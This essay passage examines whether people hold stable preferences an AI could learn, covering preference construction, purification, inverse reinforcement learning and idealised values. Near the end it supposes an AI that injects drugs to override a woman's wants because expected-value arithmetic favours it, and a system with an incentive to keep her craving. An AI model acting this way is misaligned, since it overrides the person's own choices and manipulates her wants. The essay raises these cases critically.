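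## Is there a stable reflective preference for an AI to learn?

The man who let Claude write his messages may have no settled view of them. If he approves of them in the evening but not the next morning, asking which answer is closer to what he really wants assumes that he has such a view and misreported it at least once.

Three main hypotheses could explain why people's answers change. The first is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996. It holds that people have stable preferences but learn what they are through experience, so their early answers contain many errors. The second is that preferences are constructed, meaning that people form many of their answers on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and have no stored ranking that those answers could misreport. The third is that people have stable preferences that depend on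 their state, so that a man consistently wants one thing when he is calm and another when he craves a drug.

| If a researcher... | Discovered | Constructed | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewords a question while the person's state stays the same | Answers agree more as the person gains experience | Answers keep shifting with the wording | Answers agree |
| repeats a question in another state | The gap narrows with experience of both states | Answers shift with what the state brings to mind | Answers change, then change back with the state |
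| has the person reflect by different routes | All routes lead to one answer | Routes may lead to different answers | Routes lead to one answer per state |

A craving could also make someone construct a different answer, so the best way to tell construction from state dependence is to reword the question while the person stays in the same state.

The evidence is mixed. Women who preferred pain relief during active labour, but not before or afterwards, fit the state-dependent pattern. The Cornell students who revised their investment choices seem to have been discovering their preferences, but their revised answers were only slightly more consistent across sessions than their first ones. The person who gave two very different scores to the same chatbot answer about Kanye probably had no score in mind. The same person could fit different hypotheses on different subjects. These studies measured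 choices and ratings, so endorsement may follow a different pattern.

### Settled choices

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) examined what Plott's hypothesis implies about people whose choices have stopped changing. The researchers gave 646 people online a budget to spend over 10 or 20 rounds on bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, and on imaginary fruits worth between 50 and 80 points. Participants earned real money for their points. Their initial guess at each fruit's value could be wrong by up to 25 or 49 points, and they learned the true value only by buying some.

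Participants reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds. They gradually tried fewer new fruits, and many never learned the value of every fruit. For example, if a participant initially guessed that an 80-point fruit was worth 45, it looked worse than bread, so they might never buy it. Participants usually discovered when they had overestimated a fruit but often not when they had underestimated one, so their remaining errors tended to be underestimates.

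The experiment by Delaney and colleagues shows that steady choices are weak evidence that people know what they want. A heavy drinker who expects sobriety to be dull may give the same answer every year when asked if she wants to quit, because she has never tried being sober for long. The experiment can't show that people have real tastes to discover, because the researchers assigned the values themselves. A sober year could change what the drinker enjoys as well as reveal it, so trying sobriety might not settle what she prefers.

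### Looking for the rational person inside

When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists often try to work out what is good for them by asking what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts their decisions.

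In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing a Mars bar when hungry or an apple when less hungry. Similarly, students put a median value of $7.12 on a coffee mug when selling it and $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money, and neither figure is obviously the true one.

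Infante and colleagues ask whether a person without any weaknesses would have a stable preference. They imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent item, and following it breaks no rule of reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal a stable preference.

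This argument shows only that a hidden preference need not exist. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than necessary for identical gas or electricity have made a mistake. An addict's reasons for abstaining may also be strong enough to settle what to do, even if SuperReasoner's reasons for eating fruit are not.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how well the person reasons). An economist could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that an inner agent already holds it. However, people can usually make conflicting attitudes coherent in more than one way. For example, an addict could give up either the drug or the wish to abstain.

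Purification can also remove something the person cares about. Infante and colleagues describe a method for choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risks to her health. The doctor fits her answers with a model that allows for an extra dislike of losses, removes that dislike as a bias, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. If she really does mind losing some health more than she would value gaining the same amount, the doctor has overridden her preference.

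### Eighty refusals and twenty acceptances

An AI that learns from behaviour also has to separate what people value from the errors they make. Suppose it has watched a woman make 100 choices about a drug. She refused it all 80 times that she was calm and accepted it all 20 times that she was craving it. The system assumes that her choices depend on

pull towards the drug = r + b

where r is how much she values taking the drug and b is any bias that distorts her choice. She tends to accept when the sum is positive and refuse when it is negative. With some invented numbers, the system could explain her choices in any of these ways:

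| Explanation | r + b when calm | r + b when craving | Help it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants abstinence and errs when craving | −5 + 0 | −5 + 10 | Keep the drug out of reach |
| She wants the drug and is inhibited when calm | 5 − 10 | 5 + 0 | Ease her inhibitions and make her use safer |
| She wants different things in different states | −5 + 0 | 5 + 0 | Help her find a compromise |

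Every explanation gives a score of −5 when she is calm and +5 when she is craving. Under the formula developers use to turn scores into choice probabilities, each explanation makes the full record of 100 choices about 51% likely. If the system assigned the explanations equal probability at the start, they would still be equally probable after those choices, or after a million more like them.

The four-to-one ratio depends on how often the system happened to observe her in each state, so it isn't evidence that she prefers to abstain. A system that ignored her state and treated her inconsistency as noise would give the drug a value of ln(20/80), about −1.4, and infer that she mildly prefers to abstain. If it had seen her in 20 calm moments and 80 cravings, it would have inferred the opposite.

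The system would even infer that she values only pleasure if pleasure were the only value its reward function could represent. The drug would feel good on calm days too, so the system would have to explain all 80 refusals as inhibition, even if she refused for the sake of her daughter. A system that could represent other values might make the same mistake if most of its data came from times when she craved the drug, perhaps because she opened the app only late at night, or if its developers assumed that people show what they really want when their guard is down.

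### Why more observation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including their biases. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy for every possible situation. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. Even complete knowledge of what a person would do therefore rules out no account of what they want. An AI that picks a reward function that fits and maximises it could fall short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible AI would.

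The simplest explanation of the woman's behavior may not be the right one, because some very simple explanations are absurd. She might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does at every moment, or perfectly anti-rational and want the reverse. She might also want nothing and merely behave as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these explanations are about as simple as any that fit. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as one in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that works against them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

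An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, such as "cravings distort judgement". Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that a system could simply ask the woman which of her choices were mistakes, because people's assessments of their own values and rationality vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

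*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* shows how a system can infer preferences once it has such assumptions. In its examples, a person can walk to a vegetarian café by a short route that passes a doughnut shop. A naive person takes the short route without foreseeing the temptation and ends up with a doughnut, while a sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route. The researchers gave their model a record of someone who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

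If the woman crossed the street on calm days to avoid her dealer, that would seem to favour the explanation that she wants abstinence. But the café model assumes from the start that giving in to temptation is an error, because it defines a preference as the value a meal would have without discounting for delay. Someone who sided with the craving could call the detour another inhibition.

The researchers checked the model against the opinions of 50 people, 54% of whom thought the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, given the margin of error of seven points. Human opinion is also an awkward standard because observers tend to see a person's true self in whichever desire they themselves approve of.

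Knowing which bias a person has may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters, among others, generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest the broader assumption that people use their limited time and mental effort sensibly. This makes it implausible that the woman always acts against her own interests. It also gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought, which would discount a hasty lapse. But as Levy points out, an addict may spend hours planning how to get a drug. The assumption would then count the lapse as good evidence that she wants the drug.

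### What would she want if she knew everything?

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want for themselves if they knew and vividly understood all the relevant facts. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related standard for humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this standard, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

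Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* suggests that this idea gets some of its appeal from easy cases, such as someone who drinks a glass of petrol believing it is gin. That person has a clear goal and lacks only a fact. Conflicts between values are harder. A robot with a goal written into its code could learn any number of facts and keep the goal, but people's values aren't written down like that, so the process of idealising a person helps determine which values they end up with.

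Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who read it would be glad her views had changed, but beforehand she might regard it as brainwashing. He also imagines machines that produce bliss so intense that users come to see time in them as the highest good. If idealising a person includes giving them that experience, an AI could conclude that they value pleasure above all else, and the idealised person would agree.

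David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections in the 1990s. Sobel doubted that anyone could fully know every life open to them, because some lives depend on not knowing the others. Someone who has lived in a city can't learn firsthand what it is like to be Amish and know nothing else. If she experienced the lives one after another, each could affect how she saw the next, so her verdict might depend on the order.

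Rosati argued that the effect of information depends on a person's character, and asked why anyone should defer to an informed self whose character was no longer theirs. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imagined version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain to him why this is better than a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong.

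Reflection might also have several end points. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an online post, points out that people who reflect until they no longer want to change their values are judging their final values by those same values, not by the ones they started with. If they drop one of two conflicting values, the rest become easier to reconcile, and they are unlikely to bring it back. The woman could therefore end up wholly content to use the drug or wholly content to abstain, and on Frankfurt's later account she would be satisfied in either case.

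Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses this by having the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For one person, this would mean acting only where different routes of reflection lead to the same answer. They might all lead the woman to want protection from an overdose, even if they led her to different conclusions about whether she should use the drug. This makes the standard safer but leaves many questions unanswered.

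*An overall schema* also suggests keeping the result close to the starting point. That would rule out the world of mirrors, but it privileges whatever state the person starts in, which could be a craving.

Carlsmith himself responds by giving up the idea that an idealised self has the final word. People can consult such selves and choose how far to trust them, but must at some point decide what to value. An AI could follow this approach by telling the woman where different lines of reflection might take her, but it couldn't treat its calculation as her decision.

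### Learning more than one preference

If the woman's preferences do depend on her state, a system could learn them with a reward function R(s, c), where s is her situation and c is the context, such as whether she is craving. This would predict her choices well without treating either state as mistaken. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to keep her in whichever context yields the most reward, even if that is the craving. Real-time reward creates the same problem for Bob.

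They suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but have no preference between sequences, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale. Such a system would have no reason to bring on a craving or to help her avoid one, though she asks for that help on calm days.

Asking people for their reasons could help distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well. A woman who refuses the drug because her sister would be furious sounds inhibited, but a woman who refuses it because she wants to see her daughter grow up does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in stages, in which people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then choose. If a craving changes only the weights, the woman would still say that her daughter matters to her, and the system would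 learn something it couldn't learn from her choice alone.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people in the United States who should receive a kidney and why. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. A record of only their final choices would not distinguish firm views from developing ones or guesses. But the participants were judging how strangers should be treated, not whether they endorsed their own desires, and the interviews may have created some of the views they recorded. Choice blindness is another reason for caution.

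Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop using preferences as the target of alignment. They propose that a general assistant follow the norms of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would not presume to know exactly what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It would recognise that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and leave room for those values to change. In their view, developers already do something like this, because people who compare answers during training usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, not what they want for themselves.

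Such norms can guide an assistant that doesn't know which explanation of the woman's choices is right. If she asks for help finding a dealer, it could remind her of the plan she made on Monday and ask whether she still agrees with it. But if her values can outweigh her requests, the assistant has to judge whether abstinence is one of her values or an inhibition. A procedural norm could avoid that judgement. For instance, the assistant could keep to any limit she sets unless she cancels it a day in advance. This favours whichever state she plans ahead in, so it would need a defence that she could accept in the other state.

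A cautious assistant might prefer actions that turn out tolerably under every explanation. Persuading her to wait until tomorrow seems to qualify, since waiting prevents a lapse if she wants abstinence and delays the drug by only a day if she wants it. But if the delay is long enough for the craving to pass, her calm self makes the decision and her craving self goes without. A better argument for waiting is that she can still take the drug tomorrow but can't undo an overdose. That argument is strong for heroin but weak for Alice's fast food.

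Being uncertain about what someone wants does not by itself make a system cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can override people's behaviour, for example with drug injections, and that sees a small chance that they would then genuinely want what it makes them do. Suppose it puts that chance at 2%. Leaving the woman alone is worth 10 points. Making her pursue something very easy to provide is worth 1,000 points if the new want is genuine and −5 if it is not. The expected value of overriding her is

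0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × (−5) ≈ 15

so the system overrides her, although it is 98% sure that she doesn't want what it gives her. To keep her options open, it would also need a rule against creating the wants that it then satisfies.
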